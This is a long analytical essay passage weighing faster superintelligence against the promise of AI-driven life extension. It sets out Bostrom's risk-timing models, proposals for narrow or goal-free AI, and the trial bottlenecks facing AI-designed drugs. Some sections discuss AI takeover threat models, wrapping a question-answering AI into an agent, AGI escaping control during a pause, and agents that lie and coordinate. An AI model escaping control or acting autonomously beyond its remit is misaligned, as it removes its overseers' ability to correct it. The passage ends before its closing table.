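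There is little evidence yet on how well either would work. Laboratories have confirmed several findings produced by AI systems, but Zitnik describes the full cycle, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, as "still often anecdotal".

Some people in the field doubt that tools will be enough. In an online discussion about longevity, an ageing researcher put the chance that anyone now alive will reach 200 at roughly zero unless someone develops AGI, but gave no detailed argument. The researcher also thought that people might reach that age without strong superintelligence, which would leave room for some limits on AI, though not for relying on tools alone.

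Another participant guessed that this was because, without general AI, people would not know which questions to ask or which specialised systems to build. Someone replied that an AGI no cleverer than a human would be no better at finding the right questions. That is true of a single AGI, but a million of them could follow up a million ideas, including many that the world's few researchers who study ageing would never have time to consider. Aguirre's speed limit would remove this advantage.

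If the researcher is right, waiting until AGI is safe would mean that almost nobody alive today gets a 200-year life, though future generations might. This would undermine Aguirre's argument that humanity can wait because "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards".

### Whether specialised AI can keep up

General models may become better at biology than systems built for it. Ho and colleagues found that most of the skills they measured in AI models rise together. A company that improves a general model can also sell it to every industry. And a general model can use AlphaFold as a tool, combining AlphaFold's predictions with its own ability to plan.

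Some tasks that seem narrow also need broad knowledge. Aguirre gives the example of self-driving cars. A relatively small AI system can drive fairly well, but driving safely enough to be trusted requires an extensive understanding of the world, since almost anything can appear on a road. Medicine may be similar. Predicting how an 80-year-old will respond to five drugs requires knowing much more about human life than predicting whether a molecule binds to a protein.

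Aguirre answers that developers could build AI that is neither completely narrow nor completely general. They could spend half of a limited computing budget on general training and the other half on one field. The resulting system would be superhuman in that field and close to human level elsewhere, which might make it a very good medical assistant. But Karnofsky argues that human-level AI could defeat humanity if there were enough of it, so a system like this would be safe only if people also limited the number of copies or what those copies could do.

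Bengio and colleagues instead suggest that developers first build a powerful general AI without goals, and then use it to train smaller systems, each limited to one area of science. The smaller systems could inherit some of its ability to deal with new problems. Researchers would then have specialised tools that kept up with general AI, but only after somebody had built the general one and kept it from becoming an agent. If a company trained the smaller systems with an ordinary general model, the dangerous AI would exist before the safe tools did.

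Specialised AI could also fall behind general AI and still be good enough. A tool could help find a cure without being the best at biology, just as a chess program can beat every human without being the best chess program. General AI would then outsell specialised AI without being necessary for the benefit. This would help the case for separation only if governments were willing to ban general AI even though it was the better product.

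### When the biological tool is itself dangerous

Keeping AI narrow helps guard against an AI that wants to take over, but does little to stop a person from using it to kill. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use Scientist AI to design a biological weapon or election propaganda. In *Engineering the future*, his chapter on tools, Aguirre notes that a rich person with bad intentions could already hire chemists to make a weapon, but would struggle to find a team willing to do it. AI could provide the expertise without that reluctance. Researchers have run trials to measure how much AI helps beginners with dangerous biology.

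This is why Aguirre wants stricter rules for an AI that specializes in viruses than he would normally apply to such a narrow system. He would also restrict what developers may release to the public, as governments restrict details of nuclear weapons. Bengio's group would have a second copy of Scientist AI check each question and answer, and withhold the answer if the chance of harm were too high. They say technical measures are not enough without laws and treaties.

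A person with a biological weapon could cause a catastrophe without AI gaining control of anything, so misuse doesn't refute the claim that narrow tools are poor at taking over. But an AI agent that was good at planning and bad at biology could get the expertise it lacked from a narrow tool, just as a human criminal could. The danger from a narrow tool therefore depends partly on what other AI exists.

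### Keeping autonomy out

Turning a system that answers questions into one that acts may not take much work. Bengio and colleagues describe how someone could ask Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. A short program could repeat this without human help. The 2026 proof does not rule this out, since the AI would still be answering honestly.

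This complicates any attempt to combine Bengio's design with Aguirre's rules. Aguirre counts a system as autonomous if people can easily make it carry out long tasks alone, even if it doesn't do so as released. A very capable Scientist AI could therefore count as having all three dangerous properties and face nearly the same restrictions as the agents it was meant to replace. Its developers would have to show that their safeguards stopped people from making it carry out long tasks alone.

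Companies also have good commercial reasons to add autonomy, because customers will pay for an AI that finishes a job without supervision. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) discusses the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face and similar ones. Companies have kept releasing more capable agents since then. A developer that sold only tools would therefore do little to delay the point at which some AI could take control.

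The case for separation therefore depends on limits that apply to everyone and last a long time. In the invented example used earlier, AI becomes able to take control in 2036, and patients receive a treatment for ageing in 2040. If narrow tools needed ten more years to design the treatment, patients would receive it in 2050, and the limits would have to prevent dangerous AI for more than 14 years after 2036.

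Aguirre thinks governments could enforce such limits because the supply of AI chips depends on very few companies. Only one firm makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and another makes the great majority of those chips. Chips could carry security features, like those that let Apple disable a stolen phone, that would stop large groups of them from working together without permission. The United States and China would first have to decide that neither wanted superintelligence, and then agree on how to check each other.

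Better software would gradually weaken these controls. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the computation needed for the most capable AI fell at the same rate, it would drop about 370,000-fold over 14 years. To hold AI to the same level of capability, governments would have to lower the training limit from 10²⁷ FLOP to less than 3 × 10²¹, only about 13 times what AlphaFold needed. Medical tools would benefit from the same progress, so the lower limit would not necessarily stop them. But inspectors who began with a few enormous datacentres would have to watch ordinary computers as well.

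## The view that danger comes first and speed may still be worth it

Bostrom is less hopeful than Aguirre or von Wendt about what AI will do before it becomes superintelligent. In the paper where he estimates lifespans of 1,400 years, he argues that AI just short of general intelligence is more likely to raise the world's death rate than to lower it quickly. He still thinks people alive today could gain from reaching superintelligence soon, even at a high risk of dying in the attempt, because they will die anyway without it.

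### Why death rates may rise first

The dangerous period begins when AGI is almost possible and ends when somebody puts it to full use. Bostrom suggests several ways more people might die during this period. Specialised AI systems could let many more people make new and deadlier biological weapons, or send out vast swarms of drones. They could disrupt politics and make it harder for people to know what is true. Countries might also go to war because so much would depend on who had the best AI.

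AI would do good in the same period, but it probably wouldn't save many lives quickly. Most deaths today are from old age or disease, so advances outside medicine could prevent only a small share of them. Medical advances could prevent far more, but new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach people around the world, while a weapon can kill millions without either step.

Bostrom concludes only that if the death rate changes dramatically around then, it will more probably rise than fall. He gives no probability for any of these disasters, and the rate might hardly change. The deaths he describes would come from war and misuse, so they could begin well before any AI was able to take control.

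### How a 97 per cent risk could lengthen lives

About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom treats these deaths as a harm of waiting. In reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he says that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for severe heart disease. The patient may die on the operating table, but delaying the operation is also risky, because the small risk of dying each day adds up.

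His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People have 40 years left on average without it, which is roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus the age of a typical person. With it they have 1,400 years, unless the launch kills everyone at once, which happens with probability x. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

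The general formula allows for a change in the quality of life as well as its length:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the values of a year of life before and after. If the yearly risk stays constant, life expectancy is 1 divided by that risk, so m₁/m₀ is 40/1,400. With no change in quality of life, the formula again gives a limit of 97 per cent. If life after the launch were twice as good, the limit would be 98.6 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life without improving its quality, the limit would be 33 per cent.

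The model shows only when launching raises life expectancy under its assumptions, as Bostrom told a reader who wrongly thought the paper presented 97 per cent as an acceptable risk. Many people would refuse a gamble that raised their life expectancy. Bostrom points out that few would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, even with a small bonus for playing. The model also leaves out the option of launching later, when the risk may be lower.

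### Why the order matters

The limit is so high because people have so little to lose. The table illustrates this by putting other baselines into the simple model, as if medicine had already given everyone longer lives before anyone launched superintelligence. Only the figures in the first row are Bostrom's.

| Years left without superintelligence | Highest risk at which launching raises life expectancy |
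|---|---|
| 40 | 97% |
| 200 | 86% |
| 700 | 50% |
| 1,260 | 10% |

Someone with 200 years left should still accept a very high risk if life expectancy is all that matters. Early medical progress would therefore have to be enormous before this model favoured much caution. If medicine alone gave people 1,400 years, the acceptable risk would be zero, unless superintelligence also made life better. If it doubled the quality of life, the general formula would still allow a risk of up to 50 per cent.

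### How long to wait

If safety research reduces the risk every year, a delay makes the launch safer, but some people die of ordinary causes before it happens. In Bostrom's timing model, the delay that gives people the most years of life is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and ln is the natural logarithm. If the result is zero or negative, the best time to launch is now.

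If the risk starts at 20 per cent and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the first year of waiting lowers the risk by two percentage points. In the model, about 2.5 per cent of people would die during that year, each losing an 80 per cent chance of a very long life, so the expected loss is also about two points. The net benefit of waiting is therefore small, and the best delay is eight months. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the best delay is 9.4 years. In both cases the launch goes ahead with about a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone.

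The death toll is a weaker argument for haste than this suggests. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.75 per cent of the world's population dies each year, less than a third of the model's 2.5 per cent. The model assumes everybody has the same chance of dying every year, whereas most people alive today will die decades from now. If we put 0.75 per cent into the formula, the best delay rises from eight months to about 11 years. That is somewhat too long, because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages, but the best delay would still be years rather than months.

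The delays above also assume that a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as next year. Many people care less about distant years, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At 3 per cent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 of today's years, and one of 40 is worth about 18. The risk limit in the simple model then falls from 97 to about 44 per cent. If nobody could reduce a 50 per cent risk, the best choice would change from launching at once to never launching. Discounting can instead favour an earlier launch if superintelligence would make life much better, since impatient people want the better life sooner.

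### The proposed pause after reaching AGI

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after AGI is built. Before then, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which findings will carry over. Afterward, they can test the real system under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He expects rapid progress for a few months and fairly fast progress for another year, followed by a slowdown as researchers run out of easier problems.

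In one of his eight scenarios, AGI is available from the start. Research reduces the risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for 0.3 years, then 25 per cent for one year, 5 per cent for five years, and 2 per cent after that. A risk of 50 per cent would fall to about 35 per cent after 0.3 years and 26 per cent after 1.3 years, but only to about 20 per cent after another five years. The best pause lasts 1.3 years, ending when the rate drops to 5 per cent.

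The same reasoning can favour getting to AGI faster. If AGI would otherwise take five years and the risk today is 20 per cent, the best plan in the model is to reach AGI immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years before launching superintelligence. The launch would still come 3.7 years before AGI would have arrived by default. Bostrom summarises this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends heavily on the rapid early progress, which he gives reasons to expect but has not measured.

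Somebody also has to be able to pause. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use up its lead on safety work, because such a pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he puts the current lead at a few months, which might cover the first burst of progress but not a pause of 1.3 years. A government or an international agreement could impose a longer pause, but with greater dangers. Work might move to the military or to less careful countries, and chips and software would keep improving, so AI could leap ahead when the pause ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent. As a compromise, he suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres are idle.

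### What happens if death rates change during the pause

Bostrom's model also shows how a change in the death rate affects how long the best pause is. The table gives his results for the scenario in which AGI is available from the start, with a column for each level of catastrophe risk at that point.

| Death rate once AGI is available | Discount rate | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
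| Unchanged (1 in 40 a year) | 3% | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| Doubles (1 in 20) | 3% | 2.9 months | 6.6 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Falls to 1 in 1,400 | 3% | 4.9 months | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 18.0 years |
| Falls to 1 in 1,400 | 1.5% | 1.3 years | 5.1 years | 14.9 years | 33.8 years |

If the world becomes more dangerous, as Bostrom thinks is more likely, more people die during a pause and the best pause gets shorter. It shortens only modestly even if the death rate doubles. The new dangers are a reason to hurry only if superintelligence would remove them and people could not deal with them in some other way. Many of them would come from specialised AI, so stricter control of those systems would also make waiting safer.

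A fall in the death rate has a larger effect, but mainly when the AI is very risky or people are patient. At a risk of 20 per cent and a discount rate of 3 per cent, ending almost all deaths from ageing and disease does not change the length of the pause. Most of the progress in safety comes early, and after that the main reason to stop waiting is impatience rather than the deaths that occur during the wait. Halving the discount rate extends the pause from 1.3 years to 5.1. Bostrom adds that even if people stopped dying, it could still be best to launch eventually, provided that superintelligence made life much better, people were somewhat impatient and safety kept improving.

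### Future generations

These results include only the interests of people alive now, so human extinction counts as no worse than the deaths of eight billion people. Much of the criticism concerns this choice. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds it striking because Bostrom's earlier work helped found longtermism, the view that the welfare of the enormous number of people who may live in the future matters greatly. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, but Häggström answers that Bostrom is responsible for what he publishes first, since misaligned superintelligence might arrive before that later work appears.

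Bostrom told other critics that he would not endorse this perspective as the whole truth. He thinks it is one of several moral views that deserve some weight, and that it is useful to work out what each implies. His earlier papers did this for the view that counts future people equally.

Even a little concern for future people makes the best delay much longer. One reader of Bostrom's paper reran its timing model for people willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for later generations. With a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, the delay grew from eight months to 11 years. This lowered the risk at launch from 19 per cent to about 6, and people could still expect to live about 1,000 years. For people willing to give up half their life expectancy, the delay was at least 28 years in every case.

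Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments already act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. He is probably right, but that doesn't support giving future people no weight. Habryka pointed out that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if they then lived happily until death.

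Another reader noticed that, in the simple model, a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies is equal to killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, yet anyone who cares about the future should prefer it, because the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom gave two reasons for treating the cases differently, though neither makes the first gamble attractive. He said that killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, and that some people also object to such unequal outcomes.

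### Consent and what people want

The researcher Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, which a count of healthy years leaves out. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. He accepted that the wish for the world not to end belongs in a different analysis. Leaving it out is a large omission, since many people may want this more than they want to live for 1,400 years.

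Häggström similarly thinks that ordinary people would flatly reject even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000, though this is his guess rather than a survey result. Bostrom considers the view that a life is complete at about 70 and that later years add little. He agrees that it would favour a significantly later launch, but suspects that people hold it because old age today brings illness and loneliness. As evidence he cites Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998), who asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year they would trade for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. The patients clearly valued their remaining time, but the researchers did not ask whether they would risk everyone else's lives to extend their own.

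Häggström's most serious charge is that Bostrom does not mention consent. Häggström thinks it may be too much to require everyone on Earth to agree, which would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Kulveit had similarly complained that the comparison with surgery seemed to leave out the patient's own wishes. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the risks can inform that decision whoever makes it. He also expects the real process to be neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate.

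This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but the comparison has a weakness. A heart patient risks one life and can refuse the operation. A developer that launches superintelligence risks everyone's life, including the lives of people who would rather wait. Bostrom's analysis shows that people's interests conflict, since those who are old, sick or poor generally gain from an earlier launch, while those who are young and comfortable do better with a later one. The paper adds that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off would favour speed. But a calculation of average benefit cannot settle who has the right to impose the risk on others.

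Bostrom writes that his paper's analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Kulveit predicted that people would still quote the paper loosely to argue for acceleration, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible. Häggström complains that because Bostrom says he is only working out what one moral perspective implies, he can disown the reckless recommendations that follow from it.

### Treating benefit and risk as one launch

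The models assume that all the risk from AI comes at a single moment, the launch. The AI poses no threat of takeover before then, and it is permanently safe after a successful launch. Bostrom says in a footnote that superintelligence may instead arrive through many small advances and releases, but he thinks the same trade-offs should still apply.

They apply only if the danger soon ends. If AI still had a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone after a successful launch, life expectancy would be about 93 years rather than 1,400, and the limit in the simple model would fall from 97 to 57 per cent. Likewise, pausing for a year to study AGI is safe only if the AGI cannot escape or seize control during that year. If it can, part of the risk comes before the launch, and a longer pause means more exposure to it.

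A single launch also rules out getting some benefits separately. One commenter called the choice between superintelligence and no progress a false dichotomy. Much like Aguirre, the commenter argued for more limited AI, and added that it could help people make wiser decisions about the next step. Bostrom accepts that limited AI might produce a medical breakthrough, but thinks this is more plausible if AGI is still several decades away.

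Finally, the models measure deaths rather than loss of control. Bostrom notes that the tolerable chance of misaligned superintelligence could be higher than his limits, perhaps 100 per cent, because such an AI might not kill everyone. Under these models, a person who lived 1,400 years under AI rule would count as a complete success. Another commenter objected that some of these futures could be worse than death, for example if a few powerful people used AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude.

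### Curing ageing first

If people want superintelligence soon because they are dying, a cure for ageing would let them wait. Bostrom agrees that effective treatments could push the best launch date back considerably, even before they arrive, if people were confident they were coming. He imagines people becoming sure that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90 per cent within five years. They would then face five years at the present rate and 45 at about a tenth of it, so they could wait 50 years for superintelligence with about the same chance of dying as in less than ten years today. Convincing results from early trials could therefore reduce the urgency long before most patients were treated.

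Bostrom told a commenter that progress in longevity medicine or cryonics (preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope of reviving them) would be a good way to make a later launch better for people alive today. He thinks there is a fair chance that present cryonic methods already preserve enough of a person for revival, but hardly anyone signs up. Longevity medicine would appeal to more people, though progress has been slow and the treatments might be expensive. AI short of superintelligence might speed up that progress, which he takes as another reason to pause as late as possible.

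Another commenter pointed out that the paper models safety progress in eight scenarios but never estimates how likely medicine is to extend lives first. In reply, Bostrom added some remarks but no estimate. The benefit of waiting depends on that probability. If there were a good chance of effective treatments within 20 years, many middle-aged people could wait for safer AI, but someone aged 85 probably could not.

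Longevity research might also change how AI developers behave. Some of them may be in a hurry because they hope AI will save them or their families. If they expected to live for centuries, they would have more to lose from a catastrophe and less to gain from speed. Nobody has shown that this motive is common, and companies also race for profit, prestige and an advantage over their rivals. A cure for ageing would leave those reasons in place, and if AI had helped find it, investors might want to build more powerful AI even faster.

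## What life extension requires

In Bostrom's timing model, it is better to wait longer if medicine can extend lives before superintelligence arrives, but he does not estimate how likely that is. The likelihood depends heavily on which parts of the work AI can speed up. Researchers would have to find out what causes ageing, find a treatment that slows or reverses it, and test that treatment in animals and then in people. Companies would have to make it in huge quantities, and health services would have to get it to billions of people.

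### Where more intelligence helps

Amodei borrows an idea from economics to judge how much AI would help. The marginal return to labour or capital is the extra output from one more unit of it when everything else stays the same. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei suggests asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a task and how soon.

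Amodei lists five things that can hold back even a very intelligent AI. Cells, animals and machines can only work so fast, and experiments often have to be done in sequence. The necessary data may not exist. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Human laws and habits restrict what AI can do, and so do the laws of physics. He expects AI to find ways around some of these limits over time, for example by learning from cells in a dish what researchers now learn from live animals.

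Amodei still expects a great deal from AI in biology, because he thinks a tiny number of discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. Scientists make about one such discovery a year, and many are tools for measuring or changing living things precisely, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. Scientists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei concludes from such delays that cleverness was scarce. He guesses that millions of his "virtual biologists", directing experiments as well as analysing data, could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. From this he estimates that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

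CRISPR is a good example, but we know only in hindsight which obscure fact about bacteria was important. Biologists know thousands of others, and often only experiments can show which ones lead to discoveries. Amodei also points out that the same few researchers make many of the big discoveries, which suggests skill, though better laboratories and more money could be part of the reason.

AI may have begun to make discoveries of this kind. *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Claude found a molecular machine that may be a new mechanism for editing genes. Even a sound discovery can take years to lead to a treatment. CRISPR became a gene-editing tool in 2012, and regulators first approved a treatment based on it in late 2023.

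### Cures for single diseases may come first

In November 2026, Anthropic began marketing its shares with a video in which Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. According to *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026), Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, replied that curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years was impossible. Fortune (2026) had reported in March that David Ricks, who runs the drug company Eli Lilly, also said AI was far from curing cancer.

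Amodei's own figures support a more modest forecast for cancer. He notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 per cent a year for decades. At that pace, they would fall by 64 per cent in 50 years and 87 per cent in 100, whereas he thinks reductions of 95 per cent or more are possible. Even a 64 per cent reduction would be one of the greatest achievements in medicine.

It would not make people live very much longer, though, because ageing raises the risk of almost every fatal disease at once. An adult's yearly risk of death doubles roughly every eight years, a pattern that the actuary Benjamin Gompertz described in 1825. If medicine lowered the risk at every age by a fraction f, people would have the risk of someone younger, and would gain roughly

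years gained ≈ 8 × log₂(1 / (1 − f))

Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in rich countries, so curing all of it would add a little over three years to life expectancy. Halving the risk of death from every cause would add eight years. Lowering it by 95 per cent would add only about 35, because the remaining risk would keep doubling as people aged. People would need to slow the doubling to live to 150, and stop it to reach Bostrom's 1,400 years.

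Amodei argues that a lifespan of 150 is "on trend", because life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to 75. But he acknowledges that this gain came mostly from preventing early deaths, particularly among children, and that slowing ageing will need different methods. His evidence from animals is more relevant. Some drugs already extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 per cent, and some turtles live for 200 years.

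Gradual gains could still matter a lot to people who are already old. A 70-year-old who gained eight years from better treatments might live long enough to receive a treatment that slowed ageing. Amodei hopes such gains will eventually let people reach "escape velocity", where medicine adds years faster than they use them up, though he says there is no guarantee that biology allows it.

### Finding the causes and a treatment

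AI can read everything that scientists have published about ageing, suggest causes and design molecules to act on them. But the published data may not contain the answer. The AI news site Transformer gave some reasons in August 2026. Measuring what is inside a cell usually kills it, so researchers can't follow the same cell as it changes. Many older measurements are in notebooks or on floppy disks, and the scientists who made them may never have recorded the details that matter now.

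Better experiments could fill these gaps, and robots could run many of them at once. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that robots still struggle with biological research, which involves many small decisions based on faint signals. He thinks superintelligence and better hardware could change this. Transformer expects that building a machine that can handle a wriggling mouse pup will take years, if not decades. Until then, virtual biologists would depend on trained human laboratory workers, who are in limited supply.

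Animal tests also involve waiting that extra robots cannot shorten. Mice live for two or three years, so it takes a year or more to find out whether a treatment extends their lives, even if researchers start with middle-aged mice. Many treatments that work in mice fail in people. Monkeys are more like us, but they can live for decades, and Kimmel sees no practical way to measure the lifespans of large numbers of primates.

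AI could run thousands of mouse studies at the same time and drop the worst candidates early. But if each round of experiments had to build on the last, a decade would allow only about five two-year rounds. Amodei gives a similar reason for doubting that a century of biology could fit into one year.

### AI-designed drugs so far

AI has already shortened the early work on some drugs. Insilico Medicine's rentosertib treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that mostly affects older people. AI picked the protein to target and designed the molecule that blocks it. According to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, this took about 18 months, compared with the usual four to five years.

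Testing rentosertib in people is due to take about eight years, more than five times as long as designing it. The first human trial began in 2021. In a later trial, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 on the placebo, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The final trial began treating patients in September 2026 and will follow about 320 people for a year each, with the main results due in October 2029.

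By October 2026, US regulators had not fully approved any drug that AI had discovered or designed. Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is the closest to approval, and regulators should decide on it in early 2027. In two large trials, 69 to 71 per cent of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, against 11 to 13 per cent of those on a placebo. Its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, and their head of research rejects the label "first AI-approved drug". GB-0895, an asthma treatment that its maker improved with AI, is in two trials of 786 people each, with results due in late 2028 or early 2029.

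Drugs go through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, Phase 2 gives the first real evidence of whether the drug works, and Phase 3 confirms it in more people. *Redefining drug discovery* describes an analysis of 24 AI-generated molecules that had finished Phase 1 by the end of 2023. Of these, 21 (88 per cent) succeeded, compared with 40 to 65 per cent in the past. But in Phase 2, about 40 per cent of a smaller group succeeded, which is normal for the industry.

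AI therefore seems to be good at designing safe molecules, but has not yet made researchers much better at choosing what the molecules should do. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* draws the same conclusion, but warns that the sample is small. For example, a treatment for the nerve disease ALS that Verge Genomics found using AI never got past an early trial (Bilodeau 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*).

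About 7.9 per cent of drugs that enter Phase 1 win approval, according to *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*. If AI raised the Phase 1 success rate from 50 to 88 per cent and changed nothing else, that share would rise to only about 14 per cent. The molecules behind the 88 per cent figure came from much weaker AI than today's. Drugs from newer systems may do better in Phase 2, but few have reached it.

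### Checking a drug and checking a proof

AI has advanced much faster in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI newsletter, 2026). It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

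A computer can check a written proof from the text alone, but a drug's formula does not show whether the drug will damage someone's liver after six years. So AI cannot try out huge numbers of drugs in people, as Zitnik says it can with solutions in mathematics. A failed drug may also harm patients as well as use up years of work.

A sufficiently accurate simulation of the human body would let researchers check treatments by computer, much as a proof checker verifies proofs. Amodei hopes that AI will produce better simulations and so reduce the number of clinical trials. But researchers would need detailed measurements of people to build a simulation that accurate, and many of those measurements would have to come from trials.

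### Showing that people age more slowly

Amodei also expects better drugs to get through trials faster. He argues that many trials are slow because they have to measure small benefits, such as the few extra months of life an average cancer drug provides. The first COVID vaccines worked very well and won approval in nine months.

In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, the scientist Ruxandra Teslo replies that Amodei confuses a drug's chance of success with the time it takes to test. Her example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. Researchers have an unusually good animal test for it, and 83.7 per cent of Phase 3 trials succeed, compared with an average of 57.8 per cent for all diseases. Yet only two new drugs are in late-stage development. To show that a drug prevents fractures, companies have to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, which costs $500 million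 to $1 billion. Teslo thinks ageing is the most extreme case of this problem.

Both are partly right, depending on what the treatment does. The number of deaths that a trial must record is about

deaths needed ≈ 31 / (ln R)²

where R is the death rate of the treated group divided by that of an untreated group of the same size. This gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of evidence.

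Suppose a treatment immediately halved the death rate of 70-year-olds. A trial would need to record about 65 deaths to show the benefit. About 2 per cent of 70-year-olds die each year, so a trial with about 4,300 people could do this in one year.

If the treatment only halved the speed of ageing, the risk of death would double every 16 years instead of every eight. The treated group's death rate would be just 19 per cent lower after five years, and about 11 per cent lower on average over the whole period. The trial would need about 2,400 deaths, so it would have to follow more than 20,000 people for five years. A trial in healthy 40-year-olds would take far longer, because so few of them die. Trials of a treatment that reversed ageing could therefore be almost as fast as Amodei hopes, but a treatment that slowed ageing would face the problem Teslo describes.

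Researchers could avoid some of the waiting with a biomarker, a measurement of the body that reliably predicts how long people will live. Amodei guesses that a good biomarker of ageing may be the most important thing missing. It would have to remain reliable even when people were trying hard to improve their scores. A treatment might improve the score without lengthening anyone's life, and an AI that searched millions of molecules for the best score would probably find some that did this.

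Teslo says it took 12 years to qualify bone density as a measure for osteoporosis trials, mainly because companies held the data separately, funding was poor, and the approval process was slow and unclear. AI could analyse such data much faster, but could not make companies share it. Old blood samples from people who have since died could help identify a marker of ageing. But the samples would not show that changing the marker makes people live longer, so researchers would still need to follow some treated people for years.

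One early attempt used the rentosertib trial. *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test* (Garth, 2026) reports that six "ageing clocks", which estimate a person's biological age from proteins, gave younger estimates. The drug was treating a lung disease, so these estimates may simply reflect healthier lungs.

A trial of a treatment called ER-100 comes closer to testing rejuvenation itself. In 2006, Shinya Yamanaka showed that four genes could turn adult cells back into stem cells. ER-100 uses three of them and leaves out the one most closely linked to cancer (Griffin, *Dr. Sinclair, ER-100, SL-100, and Longevity for Bean*, 2026). The aim is to make old cells work like young ones without turning them into a different kind of cell. In April 2026, an ophthalmologist injected ER-100 into one eye of a man in his early 70s with advanced glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve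 (National Geographic, *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?*, 2026).

By October, three people had received ER-100. Park (2026) reports in *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* that, according to researchers from its developer, Life Biosciences, it appeared safe and two of the three had early signs of better vision. Three patients are too few to show that it works, and if it does, it would rejuvenate cells in one part of the eye, not extend life. Human biologists also developed the basic method long before today's AI.

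### Reaching billions of people

Amodei is optimistic about the last step, because people generally use a medicine once it exists. AI could help by designing molecules that are easier to make and finding cheaper ways to produce them. Companies would still have to build factories, and someone would have to pay for the treatment in poor countries.

How hard life extension would be to provide depends largely on the treatment. Health workers gave more than five billion people a COVID vaccine in about two years, and a cheap pill might spread almost as fast. Gene therapy for every organ would be much harder to provide, especially if doctors had to adapt it to each patient.

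In *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that faster drug discovery and more efficient trials would not be enough to push lifespans past 120. They think the larger problem is that the world economy is too small and lacks the necessary tools and infrastructure. They run Mechanize, a company whose goal is to automate work across the whole economy, so this conclusion suits their business. They could still be right, depending on what treating ageing involves. Today's hospitals could not replace one organ after another for everyone, but today's factories might be able to supply everyone if a few pills were enough.

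### A possible timeline

The table gives three hypothetical timelines, in years. All three assume that scientists already understand ageing well enough to know roughly what to target, and that at least one treatment from the first set of candidates works. The first timeline uses today's methods. The second adds powerful AI, but researchers still have to count deaths in Phase 3. In the third, they already have a biomarker that regulators trust.

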